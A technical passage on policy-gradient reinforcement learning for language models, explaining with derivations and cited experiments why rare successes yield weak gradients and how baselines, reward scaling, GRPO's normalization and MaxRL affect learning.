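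Prompts with little reward variance before training also tended to change least during reinforcement learning. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward standard deviation and the size of the change in its average reward was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning. This fits the theory, but it doesn't prove that small exact gradients caused the failures, because PPO estimated the gradient from samples, and a prompt with few good answers has both a small gradient and a poor estimate of it. The classification experiments are better evidence on the cause, although they are much further from how people use language models.

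### Starting from supervised fine-tuning

Three common adjustments failed to solve the problem. On NarrativeQA, PPO with its default settings reached a training reward of 0.101. Razin and colleagues tried three values of each adjustment, and every run did worse:

- Raising the learning rate by a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000 gave at most 0.053. A higher learning rate enlarges the updates from all prompts alike, so the hard ones still contribute almost nothing by comparison.
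- Raising the temperature, which flattens the model's token probabilities, gave at most 0.077.
- Adding an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the probabilities spread out, gave at most 0.080.

A higher temperature or an entropy bonus can make the gradient larger, but it pushes the model towards more varied text rather than better text. Bad answers vastly outnumber good ones, so extra variety rarely produces a good one.

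A supervised phase before reinforcement learning raised the training reward from 0.101 to 0.537. Most of this gain came from the supervised phase itself, which reached 0.493 alone in a separate set of runs. The increase therefore shows that the combination works, but gives little evidence of how much the supervised phase helped the later reinforcement learning.

A smaller experiment on the same dataset gives better evidence. Its supervised phase used only 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the training steps. This left the model with a noticeably lower reward than a full supervised phase, but reinforcement learning then closed most of the gap, reaching 96% of the reward it achieved after the full phase. The short supervised phase had also greatly reduced the number of prompts with little reward variance. A few examples seem to have been enough to teach the model what kind of output the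 task required, after which its answers differed enough in quality for reinforcement learning to improve them.

This is encouraging for tasks where the model fails mainly because of format. It is weaker evidence for hard mathematics, where a model may write in the right format and still be unable to find a solution. A few worked examples may not make it more likely to solve other hard problems.

### Earlier evidence from machine translation

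Researchers recognized the need for a good starting point years before anyone proved the theorem. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* that there are so many possible texts that a model starting with random parameters has practically no chance of finding a good text by trial and error.

Their algorithm, MIXER, begins with ordinary supervised training. It then applies REINFORCE to the last few words of each text while continuing supervised training on the words before them. The reinforced part grows in stages until it covers the whole text (*Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, a 2018 survey). Ranzato and colleagues reported better results than supervised training alone on summarization, translation and image captioning. But *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization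 of SPIDEr* (2016) found MIXER very sensitive to the schedule for extending the reinforced part and to other settings, including the learning rate.

A good starting point also limits what the model can learn. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) simulated the choice of a single token from a vocabulary of 30,715, with starting probabilities taken from a real translation model. The best token earned 2, the ten tokens most likely at the start earned 1, and all others earned 0. After 100,000 steps of REINFORCE, the best token had become the most likely only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps.

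The exact gradient helps explain this. In a softmax model, the slope of the expected reward with respect to a token's logit is the token's probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average reward. If the average is close to 1, a best token with a probability of 0.0001 has a slope of only about 0.0001, even though its reward is twice the average. Their simulation used samples, however, so noise in the estimates also contributed.

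Choshen and colleagues then trained a complete translation system. REINFORCE raised its score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, from 30.31 to 30.73. When they gave every translation a reward of 1, the score still rose to 30.72. They suspected that much of the benefit came from a "peakiness effect", in which training concentrates probability on tokens that were already likely, whatever their reward. Even with a constant reward, each individual update raises the probability of the tokens just sampled, which are usually likely ones.

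Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, disputed this explanation. They argued that the earlier experiment left little to learn because the model received rewards on the same kind of text as in its supervised training. Their own version of that setting also produced small gains, at most about 0.5 BLEU. They then took a model trained on one collection of texts and rewarded it for good translations of another. The best version of REINFORCE raised its score from 20.35 to 24.86, and minimum risk training, a related method that compares five sampled translations at a time, raised it to 27.08. A constant reward made the model more peaked but didn't notably improve its score.

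Kiegeland and Kreutzer's results show that the reward can matter a great deal and that peakiness alone does not explain the gains, but not that reinforcement learning can work without a good starting point. A model with a BLEU score of 20 already produces translations of varying quality, so the reward can distinguish between them. Kiegeland and Kreutzer write that all the methods they tested would fail from scratch, because a random policy would never sample a translation with a non-zero reward. Supervised fine-tuning on reference translations of the new texts also scored higher than any of these methods, at 29.38.

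### Reasoning models

The models in the experiments by Razin and colleagues were small even by 2023 standards, and none of the rewards came from human feedback. Developers now usually apply reinforcement learning to models that already follow instructions, so failures like the one on NarrativeQA, where the model did not attempt the task, are probably less common. Hard problems still have a low p, but nobody can sum the gradient over all possible solutions to a mathematics problem, so experiments on large models cannot distinguish a small true gradient from a noisy estimate as cleanly as the classification tests did.

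*Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives a bound on the gradient for a single prompt that is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that a sampled response earns reward. The square root appears when the algorithm divides rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does. At p = 0.0001, this factor is 0.01 instead of 0.0001, so the division makes the exact gradient a hundred times larger. The gradient still goes to zero as p does, though some objectives give low-p prompts even more weight, scaling them by 1/p.

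Larger steps could in principle make up for a small gradient, but only up to a point. *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* (2025) proves that learning converges when the step size is below a certain threshold and that performance collapses above it. The threshold depends on the length of the answers, the success rate and the size of the Gradient Gap, which is the paper's term for the direction from low-reward towards high-reward answers. The paper reports that GRPO training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B agreed with these predictions. A learning rate chosen to speed up the hardest prompts may therefore be too high for others in the same batch.

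*LongRLVR* (2026) analyses a further difficulty with tasks that have several necessary steps, using questions about long documents. In its model, the policy selects passages, and the reward depends only on the final answer. The exact gradient for selecting a given passage is at most proportional to the product of p(1 − p), where p is now the probability of selecting that passage, and the probability that the rest of the selection makes the passage useful. Suppose an answer requires four passages and the policy selects each one independently with a probability of 0.1. The gradient for any one of them is then 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1³, or 0.00009, because selecting it earns nothing unless the policy also selects the other three.

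## What does subtracting a baseline achieve?

A baseline is a number that the algorithm subtracts from an answer's reward before multiplying by the score function. It leaves the exact gradient unchanged and can only make the estimate less noisy, so it can't help when the exact gradient is close to zero. The noise reduction is large when the model usually succeeds. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a success probability of 1%, the reduction is normally about 1%, and some common baselines add noise.

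### Why the average update stays the same

Write b for the baseline. The score function g averages to zero over the texts that the policy produces, so

E[(R − b) g] = E[R g] − b × E[g] = E[R g] = ∇J

The baseline b can come outside the average only if it does not depend on the sampled answer. It may depend on the prompt, on rewards from earlier training steps or on other answers to the same prompt. In the token-by-token version it may also depend on the text so far, because each token's score function averages to zero given the tokens before it.

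If the baseline b were the answer's own reward, every weight would be zero and the model would learn nothing. A group mean causes a little of this error because, in a group of N answers, each answer's own reward makes up 1/N of the mean subtracted from it. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting bias as negligible. For a plain group mean, the average update is exactly (N − 1)/N times the true gradient. With groups of eight, it has the right direction but is 12.5% too small, which a slightly higher learning rate would correct.

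### The constant with the least variance

Different baselines give the same average update but different amounts of scatter. Li, Xu and colleagues derive the best constant in an appendix. The variance of the estimate from one answer is its mean squared length minus the squared length of its mean. The mean is ∇J for every b, so only the first term matters:

E[(R − b)² |g|²] = E[R² |g|²] − 2b × E[R |g|²] + b² × E[|g|²]

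Here |g| is the length of the score function. The right-hand side is a parabola in b, and setting its derivative to zero gives

b* = E[R |g|²] / E[|g|²]

This is an average reward, with each answer weighted by the squared length of its score function. Answers with long score functions cause the largest updates, so the baseline should match their rewards most closely.

If the length of the score function is unrelated to the reward, b* is the average reward, which is p for rewards of 0 and 1. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calls the average reward the optimal baseline without stating this condition. When the condition fails, the average reward can be far from optimal, as in the toy policy with one right and one wrong answer. The score function there is 1 − p for the right answer and −p for the wrong one, which makes b* equal to 1 − p. At p = 0.01, the best baseline is 0.99, while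 the average reward is 0.01. With b = 0.99, a right answer contributes 0.01 × 0.99 and a wrong answer contributes (−0.99) × (−0.01). Both equal 0.0099, the true gradient, so a single sample of either answer gives the exact gradient. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) derives the same optimum for a related algorithm.

This trick doesn't carry over to language models. It relies on there being only two possible answers, so that ruling out one leaves the other. A mathematics problem has an enormous number of wrong answers, and making one less likely mostly makes other wrong answers more likely.

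### Rare successes leave little noise to remove

For rewards of 0 and 1, the best constant baseline reduces the mean squared length of the estimate by exactly the fraction b*. If the length of the score function is unrelated to the reward, this fraction is p, and the mean squared length falls from p to p(1 − p) in units of E[|g|²]. At p = 0.9 it falls from 0.9 to 0.09. At p = 0.01 it falls only from 0.01 to 0.0099, which is about the same reduction in noise as drawing 101 answers instead of 100.

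A moderate relation between the score function's length and the reward makes little difference. If the squared length is on average ten times as large for correct answers as for wrong ones, then at p = 0.01 the best constant baseline, b*, is about 0.092 and still removes only 9%.

Subtracting a baseline helps only a little here because failures earn zero. If one answer in a hundred succeeds, the other ninety-nine already have a weight of zero and add no noise. Nearly all the noise comes from the rare successes, and a baseline of 0.01 only lowers their weight from 1 to 0.99.

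Too high a baseline is worse than none. If length and reward are unrelated, the mean squared length for any b is

p(1 − p) + (b − p)²

This exceeds p, the value without a baseline, when b is greater than 2p. At p = 0.01, any baseline above 0.02 therefore adds noise.

### The zero point of the reward is arbitrary

Suppose the checker returned 0 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The difference between success and failure would be the same, and so would the exact gradient. But every failure would have a weight of −1, and successes, with a weight of 0, would contribute nothing to the update. The table gives the mean squared length of the estimate in the same units as before.

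| Success probability | Rewards 1 and 0, no baseline | Rewards 0 and −1, no baseline | Either scheme, minus the average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

At p = 0.01, subtracting the average reward reduces the mean squared length of the gradient estimate a hundredfold if success earns 0 and failure earns −1, but hardly changes it if success earns 1 and failure earns 0. This is because shifting all rewards by a constant amounts to choosing a baseline, and giving failures zero is almost the best choice when failures are common. So if a baseline helps a lot on hard problems, the reason may only be that the original rewards had a poorly chosen zero point.

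### How much can a model learn from its failures?

As in the previous section, a is the average score function over correct answers. The average over wrong ones is now c, because b stands for the baseline. Since p × a + (1 − p) × c = 0,

−c = p/(1 − p) × a

On average, pushing wrong answers down therefore moves the policy in the same direction as pushing correct answers up. One failure has only p/(1 − p) times the effect of one success, or 1/99 at p = 0.01, but failures are 99 times as common. With a baseline of b, successes contribute p(1 − b) × a to the average update and failures contribute pb × a. The total is p × a for every b, and failures contribute a fraction b of it.

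However, the signal from failures is very hard to detect, because the score function of one wrong answer mostly reflects its own wording and mistakes. If score functions are about equally large for right and wrong answers, the mean over failures in any direction is at most about p/(1 − p) times the typical size of a single value. The signal from failures alone therefore matches the noise only after at least about ((1 − p)/p)² failures, or roughly 9,800 at p = 0.01. An estimate that also uses the successes can reach the same signal-to-noise ratio with about 100 answers, of which one is correct on average.

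If a policy assigns a logit to each complete answer, lowering the log-probability of one answer raises the logits of the others in proportion to their current probabilities. Most of the increase therefore goes to answers that are already likely, and on a hard problem these are wrong too.

The choice of baseline makes a visible difference when every answer in a group earns zero reward. A running average or a learned prediction does not come from the current group, so it can be positive even when all eight answers fail. If it is 0.01, each answer gets a weight of −0.01 and the policy moves slightly away from all eight. On average this movement is towards success, but at p = 0.01 the signal is at most about 3% of the scatter. A group mean is zero here, so it produces no update and discards the little information the failures contain.

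### Baselines in use

The baseline that takes the least computation is a running average of past rewards. Ahmadian and colleagues used the average of all rewards since the start of training. In *Machine Comprehension by Text-to-Text Neural Question Generation*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model to write questions about a passage. They subtracted a running mean from the reward and divided by a running standard deviation, and found that this stabilized learning.

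A running average needs no extra samples, but it applies the same baseline to every prompt. Suppose the model solves 30% of all problems, so b = 0.3. On a problem with p = 0.01, every failure gets a weight of −0.3, and the mean squared length rises from 0.01 to 0.094, making the noise more than nine times worse.

*Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie et al., 2016) computes a separate baseline for each image. The model writes one caption by always choosing the most likely token, as it would at test time, and that caption's score is the baseline. A sampled caption gets a positive weight only if it scores higher. The method requires one extra pass through the model and no second network. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) replaced this baseline with one that Mnih and Rezende proposed in 2016, and reported better results without extra computation.

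Captioning scores take many values, but a checker gives this single greedy answer either 0 or 1. On a hard problem the score is almost always 0, so subtracting it leaves plain REINFORCE.

PPO's critic can in principle lower its prediction after a mistake, so different tokens in the same answer can get different weights. But the critic has to learn from the same rare successes as the policy, so its predictions can be inaccurate. If it predicts 0.05 where the true value is 0.01, the mean squared length of the gradient estimate is about 15% higher than with no baseline.

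PPO can also use the critic to replace part of the actual reward with predictions about the rest of the text. This lowers the variance further than subtracting a baseline does, but it biases the gradient. Ahmadian and colleagues tried four settings of this trade-off on a dialogue task with Llama-7B. The more the algorithm relied on predictions, the lower the reward it reached, and the setting with no such bias did best.

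The baselines of RLOO and GRPO adapt to each problem without a second network, at the cost of generating more answers.

### One success in eight answers

Suppose one answer in a group of eight is correct. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other seven, so the correct answer gets a weight of 1 − 0 = 1 and each wrong answer gets 0 − 1/7 = −1/7. The group mean is 1/8, and subtracting it gives weights of 7/8 and −1/8. RLOO's weights are 8/7 times as large, an instance of the general factor N/(N − 1) in Lambert's textbook. The two updates therefore have the same direction:

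RLOO: 1/8 × (g of the correct answer − average g of the seven wrong answers)

group mean: 7/8 of the same vector

Plain REINFORCE would use only the first term, 1/8 × g of the correct answer. At p = 0.01, the seven wrong answers add noise but almost no signal. The average of seven independent vectors of similar length has about 1/7 the mean squared length of a single one. Across all possible groups, and again assuming that length is unrelated to reward, the variance of RLOO is about 13% higher than with no baseline.

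The extra noise comes from estimating RLOO's baseline from only seven rewards. In general, the baseline reduces variance only if the success probability p is greater than about 1/N, where N is the group size, or roughly 12.5% for groups of eight. *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gets a more accurate mean on hard prompts by sampling more answers to them and averaging the rewards of all those answers.

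Even so, a baseline can help with hard problems indirectly. In a batch with one prompt at p = 0.9 and one at p = 0.01, RLOO with eight answers per prompt reduces the sum of their mean squared weights from 0.91 to 0.114, about eightfold. Nearly all of this reduction comes from the easy prompt, but both prompts update the same parameters, so much less noise now obscures the effect of a rare success on the hard one.

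### Early comparisons on dialogue and summaries

Ahmadian and colleagues compared several of these baselines in 2024 by training Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B against reward models. The table gives each win rate, the percentage of resulting texts that GPT-4 judged better than reference texts.

| Method | Baseline | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 answers per prompt | mean of the others | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
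| RLOO, 2 answers per prompt | mean of the others | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE | running average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Token-by-token policy gradient | learned | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | learned | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

RLOO did best throughout, but the comparison doesn't show how much of this was due to its baseline. RLOO also generated more answers per prompt, and averaging over more answers reduces noise by itself. The table includes no run without a baseline.

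### Tests of the optimal baseline

More recent work tries to use b* itself. Computing it exactly takes too much computation, because finding the length of each answer's score function requires a separate backward pass. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, assume that the tokens' contributions to the score function are about equal in length and point in unrelated directions. The squared length of the score function is then proportional to the number of tokens, and b* becomes the average reward weighted by answer length.

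They compared this baseline with GRPO on a model already trained with supervision on long worked solutions. Both methods used eight answers per problem, and the scores are averages over the last five checkpoints. The new baseline scored 95.26% on MATH-500, against 95.10% for GRPO, and 68.50% against 67.96% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. On the 2025 AIME it scored slightly lower, 50.00% against 50.21%.

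The chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts rose more on the 2025 AIME, from 81.33% to 85.33%. But that competition has only 30 problems, so the gain is little more than one problem. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so the baseline was not the only difference between the two methods.

Li, Xu and colleagues dispute the assumption about length. In their measurements, longer answers within a group tended to have score functions with smaller norms. Instead of relying on length, they estimate each token's contribution from the model's probabilities. A token that the model was almost certain to choose contributes almost nothing, and an unlikely one contributes much more. They use this estimate to compute either a single baseline for the whole answer or a separate baseline for each position, based only on the contributions up to that position.

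Each method trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with eight billion parameters, on the DAPO problems, with 16 answers per problem. The table gives the highest accuracy (in percent) each method reached during training.

| Baseline | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean (GRPO) | 25.31 | 31.35 | 90.50 |
| Mean of the others (RLOO) | 24.38 | 28.96 | 90.56 |
| Weighted by length | 27.29 | 35.31 | 93.31 |
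| Weighted by estimated score function, one per answer | 30.10 | 33.13 | 90.75 |
| Weighted by estimated score function, one per position | 30.31 | 37.29 | 93.43 |

The per-position baseline did best on all three tests. The comparison uses each run's highest score, which favours runs that fluctuate a lot, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. The evidence on stability is stronger. With the other baselines, accuracy eventually collapsed as the gradient suddenly grew, while runs with the per-position baseline remained stable. The per-position baseline also did about as well with four answers per prompt as with 32, and using four cut the number of generated tokens by 66% on ordinary problems.

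This may considerably reduce the compute needed to train on problems that the model sometimes solves, but it doesn't help when every answer fails. All five baselines in the table are averages of the group's own rewards, so they are zero when every reward is zero, however the rewards are weighted. Hao and colleagues removed problems with no correct answers from their data before training.

If the reward includes a penalty for straying from the reference model, answers that all earn zero for correctness can still receive different total rewards. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives a minimum-variance baseline for this combined reward. But when every answer is wrong, the differences come only from the penalty, so they don't indicate which answer was closer to being right.

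### Training on successes alone

If failures carry so little signal, training might work nearly as well without them. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested RAFT++, which trains only on a model's correct answers and clips the updates as PPO does. They used four answers per problem and averaged accuracy over three mathematics tests. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RAFT++ reached 56.1% and GRPO 56.3%. With Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller general-purpose model, the figures were 27.6% and 28.4%.

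RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO eventually overtook it. The slowdown came once the entropy of RAFT++'s policy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, had become low. A change to the clipping rule that kept the entropy higher also improved RAFT++'s later results. This suggests that training on failures helps mainly by keeping the model from settling too early on a few kinds of solution. That is consistent with the calculation above, in which a single failure gives almost no information about where the correct answers are.

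The same researchers found that wrong answers can also harm training. Their version of REINFORCE used rewards of 1 and −1 with no baseline, so when all four answers in a group were wrong, the update pushed down the probability of each at full strength. At p = 0.01, the mean squared weight is about 25 times as large with these rewards as it would be after subtracting the average reward. In tests on Llama-3.2-3B, removing prompts with only wrong answers improved training reward the most, while removing prompts with only correct answers helped little.

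"A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning" concludes that GRPO's main advantage over REINFORCE is that it ignores groups in which every sampled answer is wrong. One of the paper's own results doesn't fit this explanation. Subtracting the group mean also gives every answer in such a group a weight of zero, but in the paper's test it did not improve the reward, and it moved the model further from its starting point. A checker that gives wrong answers 0 instead of −1 prevents all-wrong groups from doing damage.

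### Effects that variance does not explain

Two baselines with the same variance can lead to different policies. Chung and colleagues simulated a choice between three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy started with a probability of about 0.6% on the best action and 88% on the worst. They used the natural policy gradient, which in this setting divides each update by the probability of the sampled action, so sampling a rare action causes a very large step.

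The variance of the gradient estimate is a quadratic function of the baseline with its minimum at b*, so baselines of b* + ½ and b* − ½ give equal variance. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs reached the best action. With the lower one, the policy quickly settled on a single action, which in some runs was the one worth 0.7 instead of the best. Even b* sometimes led to the wrong action. Chung and colleagues prove that for some problems the minimum-variance baseline can lead the policy to settle on a wrong action, while a baseline with higher variance reaches the best action with probability 1.

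A low baseline gives most sampled actions a positive weight, so the policy tends to repeat them. Raising the baseline gives mediocre actions a negative weight, which makes other actions more likely and keeps the policy exploring.

In *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023) prove a more general result for the natural policy gradient. If every action earns a positive reward and there is no baseline, the policy may never converge to the best action. With the average reward as the baseline and a suitable learning rate, it converges with probability 1. The variance is unbounded in both cases, so lower variance can't explain the improvement. Mei and colleagues attribute it to less aggressive updates.

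These results apply only partly to rare successes. With rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, a wrong answer never gets a positive weight, so the policy can't get stuck by reinforcing it. The policy can get stuck this way when wrong answers receive some reward, as they do with partial credit or a reward model. Language model training also rarely uses the natural policy gradient, although Chung and colleagues saw similar patterns with the ordinary policy gradient.

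Guaranteed convergence can still be slow. Mei and colleagues' bound on the expected shortfall in reward after t steps is proportional to 1/(E[c²] × t), where c is now the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in training. Since c can't be higher than the best action's starting probability, the factor 1/E[c²] is at least 10,000 if that action starts at 1%.

### What happens when rewards are random?

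Random rewards are a simple way to test whether an algorithm follows the true gradient. If the reward doesn't depend on the answer, every policy has the same expected reward, so the exact gradient is zero. Individual updates still change the model, but an unbiased method should show no systematic trend.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues ran this test with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems, after other researchers had reported that GRPO could improve such models even with random rewards. Accuracy stayed flat with random rewards under RLOO and REBEL, a method related to the natural policy gradient, but both improved the model when the rewards were genuine. PPO and GRPO changed accuracy considerably with random rewards, and GRPO raised it with one seed and lowered it with another.

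Subtracting the group mean can't cause this. It makes the weights in each group sum to zero, and if the rewards are random, every answer is equally likely to get a high one, so each answer's weight averages to zero whatever the text contains. Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't change that. This suggests that the cause is clipping, which takes effect when the algorithm makes several updates from the same batch.

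Oertell and colleagues also simulated a choice between two actions with the same expected reward. REINFORCE favoured neither action, but GRPO drifted towards whichever was more likely at the start. In a language model, a similar drift would favour answers that are already common, and on a hard problem those are usually wrong.

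## Does a larger reward for a rare success help?

If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, rewarding a correct answer with 1,000 instead of 1 does not make the gradient estimate more reliable, because it increases the signal and the noise by the same factor. A group without a correct answer still gives no gradient. The size of a reward matters only when it gives some prompts or answers more weight relative to others. GRPO gives hard prompts some extra weight in this way, and a newer method, maximum likelihood reinforcement learning, gives them more.

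### Multiplying every reward by a constant

Multiplying every reward by c multiplies each answer's contribution to the gradient estimate, R(y) × g(y), by c. The contribution's mean and root mean square in any direction grow by the same factor, so their ratio is still at most √p for a single answer. In the toy policy with p = 0.01 and groups of eight, raising the reward from 1 to 100 raises the true gradient from 0.0099 to 0.99 and the estimate from a group with one success from 0.124 to 12.4. That estimate is still 12.5 times too large, and 92% of groups still give an estimate of zero.

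With plain gradient ascent, multiplying the rewards by c has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by c. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien et al., 2026), which compares many ways to weight answers, therefore treats the overall scale of the weights as a hidden change to the learning rate. Larger rewards can help if the learning rate was too low, but so can raising the learning rate directly.

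Most training setups cancel the effect of multiplying the reward by a constant c. Adam cancels c when it rescales the gradient. GRPO cancels it earlier, when it divides the differences between rewards by their standard deviation, because both are proportional to c.

### When does the size of a reward matter?

Increasing the reward for success on one prompt makes that prompt count for more in the batch. For two prompts with success probabilities p = 0.5 and p = 0.01, the exact gradients contain the factors 0.25 and 0.0099, so multiplying the reward on the harder prompt by about 25 would make the two comparable. But the variance grows with the square of the reward. Even after subtracting the average reward, the harder prompt's gradient estimate would have about 25 times the variance of the easier one's.

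The size of the reward also matters when the objective includes a penalty for straying from the reference model. Multiplying the reward by c has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the penalty weight β by c. If a correct answer earns c and an incorrect one earns 0, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by e^(c/β). For example, if the reference model succeeds 0.1% of the time and β is 0.5, the best policy succeeds 0.7% of the time with a reward of 1 and 96% of the time with a reward of 5. A larger reward therefore raises the best policy's success rate, but the model still has to find correct answers by sampling. GRPO removes this effect because it normalizes the rewards before adding the penalty.

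When rewards take more than two values, the gap between an excellent answer and a mediocre one matters too. Suppose four answers in a group of eight earn 0, three earn 1 and one earns 2. GRPO gives the best answer a weight of 1.98 and the three mediocre ones 0.54 each. If the best answer earns 10 instead, its weight rises to 2.62 and the weight of each mediocre answer falls to −0.20, so the update makes the mediocre answers less likely.

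But if the other seven answers all earn the same reward, the best answer gets a weight of 2.65 whether it beats them by a little or a lot. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards.

Research outside language offers little guidance. In *Effects of Sparse Rewards of Different Magnitudes in the Speed of Learning*, Vargas, Andjelic and Barati Farimani (2020) trained a simulated robot that received −1 at each step until it reached its goal and 0 afterwards. Extra penalties at random moments improved its success rate up to a point, while random bonuses made it worse. But they used one task and one random seed, and their algorithm relabelled about 80% of its training examples as successes with a reward of 0. The extra penalties therefore also changed how real experience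 compared with relabelled experience.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

If k of N answers are correct, GRPO's advantages are

correct answer: √((N − k)/k)

wrong answer: −√(k/(N − k))

With one success in a group of eight, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives advantages of about 2.65 for the success and −0.38 for each failure. Without the division, they would be 0.875 and −0.125, about a third as large. The division matters more in larger groups. For a single success, *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the difference at up to tenfold for groups of 64 to 128.

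The division multiplies every weight in a group by the same number, so it doesn't change the direction of that group's update. What it changes is how much the group counts relative to others in the batch. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the update for one group exactly:

GRPO: σ × (average g of correct answers − average g of wrong answers)

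without the division: σ² × (the same difference)

where σ = √(k(N − k))/N is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Without the division, the multiplier is 0.11 for one success in eight and 0.25 for four in eight. With the division, these become 0.33 and 0.5, so the harder group gains ground.

For very large groups, σ approaches √(p(1 − p)), so dividing by σ weights each prompt by 1/√(p(1 − p)). This weight is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at both p = 0.01 and p = 0.99, so nearly solved prompts are weighted as heavily as nearly impossible ones.

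Small groups give hard prompts much less extra weight than this formula implies. A mixed group of eight has at least one success, so its measured success rate is at least 1/8, even if the true rate is 1%. The factor 1/σ then lies between 2 and about 3, so dividing by σ changes the relative weight of two mixed groups by at most a factor of about 1.5. If the advantage were computed from the true success rate of 1%, a correct answer would get 9.95 instead of at most 2.65. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) describes the underlying problem. Only mixed groups produce an update, so their success rates are biased estimates of the prompt's true rate, and dividing by σ rescales this bias without removing it.

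Bay and Yearick estimated the effect for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, using success rates that another team had measured by having Llama-3.1-8B attempt each problem 64 times. They calculated the share of the total gradient that comes from prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90%. The division raises this share from 13.9% to 24.7% with very large groups, but only from 14.3% to 17.0% with groups of eight.

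They also simulated 6,000 prompts, each with its own single parameter. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. The division also at least doubles the size of every step, so a higher effective learning rate may explain part of this difference. They didn't train a language model in their experiments.

### The dispute over the division

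Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object that the division introduces a "question-level difficulty bias" by giving extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO (GRPO Done Right), only subtracts the group mean and so follows the gradient of the average success rate.

The extra weight is a mistake if the goal is the highest average success rate on the training prompts. But someone who cares more about progress on hard prompts may want it, although the division also favours prompts that are already nearly solved.

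The experiments by Liu and colleagues don't show whether a larger reward for a rare success helps. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems and found that Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter without reducing accuracy. But GRPO divides by answer length, so it penalizes each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one. Dr. GRPO also removes this division, which is the more likely reason for the shorter answers.

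In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend the division as a way to choose a suitable step size for each prompt. When p is close to 0 or 1, the expected reward and its slope both change slowly, so a longer step is safe. Near p = 0.5 the slope can change faster, so the step should be shorter. They prove that the division improves a bound on the speed of learning under certain conditions. The proof assumes exact gradients, one correct answer per prompt and no interference between prompts, so it doesn't cover the noise that makes rare successes difficult to learn from.

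They then compared three versions using groups of eight and three random seeds. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and the 7-billion-parameter model trained on MATH. The table gives final accuracy in percent.

| Advantage | GSM8K, easier part (1.5B) | GSM8K, harder part (1.5B) | MATH level 2 (1.5B) | MATH training problems (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
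| Divided by the group's standard deviation | 97.2 | 87.1 | 58.3 | 85.9 |
| Divided by the whole batch's standard deviation | 96.1 | 85.3 | 55.7 | 85.4 |
| Not divided | 95.1 | 84.2 | 54.1 | 86.1 |

The smaller model gained two to four points from the division, even though every version used the learning rate that was best without it. For the larger model, which solved 68% of its training problems from the start, the differences were no larger than the variation between seeds. In a single run on harder problems, the division raised the larger model's score on a small competition test by about six points.

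During the first 100 steps with the smaller model, when the answers in many groups were all correct or all incorrect, the three versions performed about equally. The advantage of the division appeared later, once the model was solving different prompts at clearly different rates. The division therefore seems to help somewhat in the middle of training, but there is little sign that it helps a model get its first successes.

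### Following the gradient of log p

A stronger way to favour hard prompts is to maximize the average logarithm of the success probability instead of the success probability itself. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, develop this idea under the name MaxRL. By the chain rule,

∇log p = ∇p / p

so a prompt at p = 0.01 gets 50 times the weight of a prompt at p = 0.5. Raising p from 1% to 2% is then worth as much as raising it from 50% to 100%, since both double it. Supervised fine-tuning gets its speed on rare answers from the same logarithm.

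The gradient of log p also has a simple form. Since ∇p = p × a, where a is again the average score function over correct answers, dividing by p leaves just a. MaxRL estimates it by averaging over the correct answers in the group:

REINFORCE: (1/N) × sum of g over the correct answers

MaxRL: (1/k) × sum of g over the correct answers

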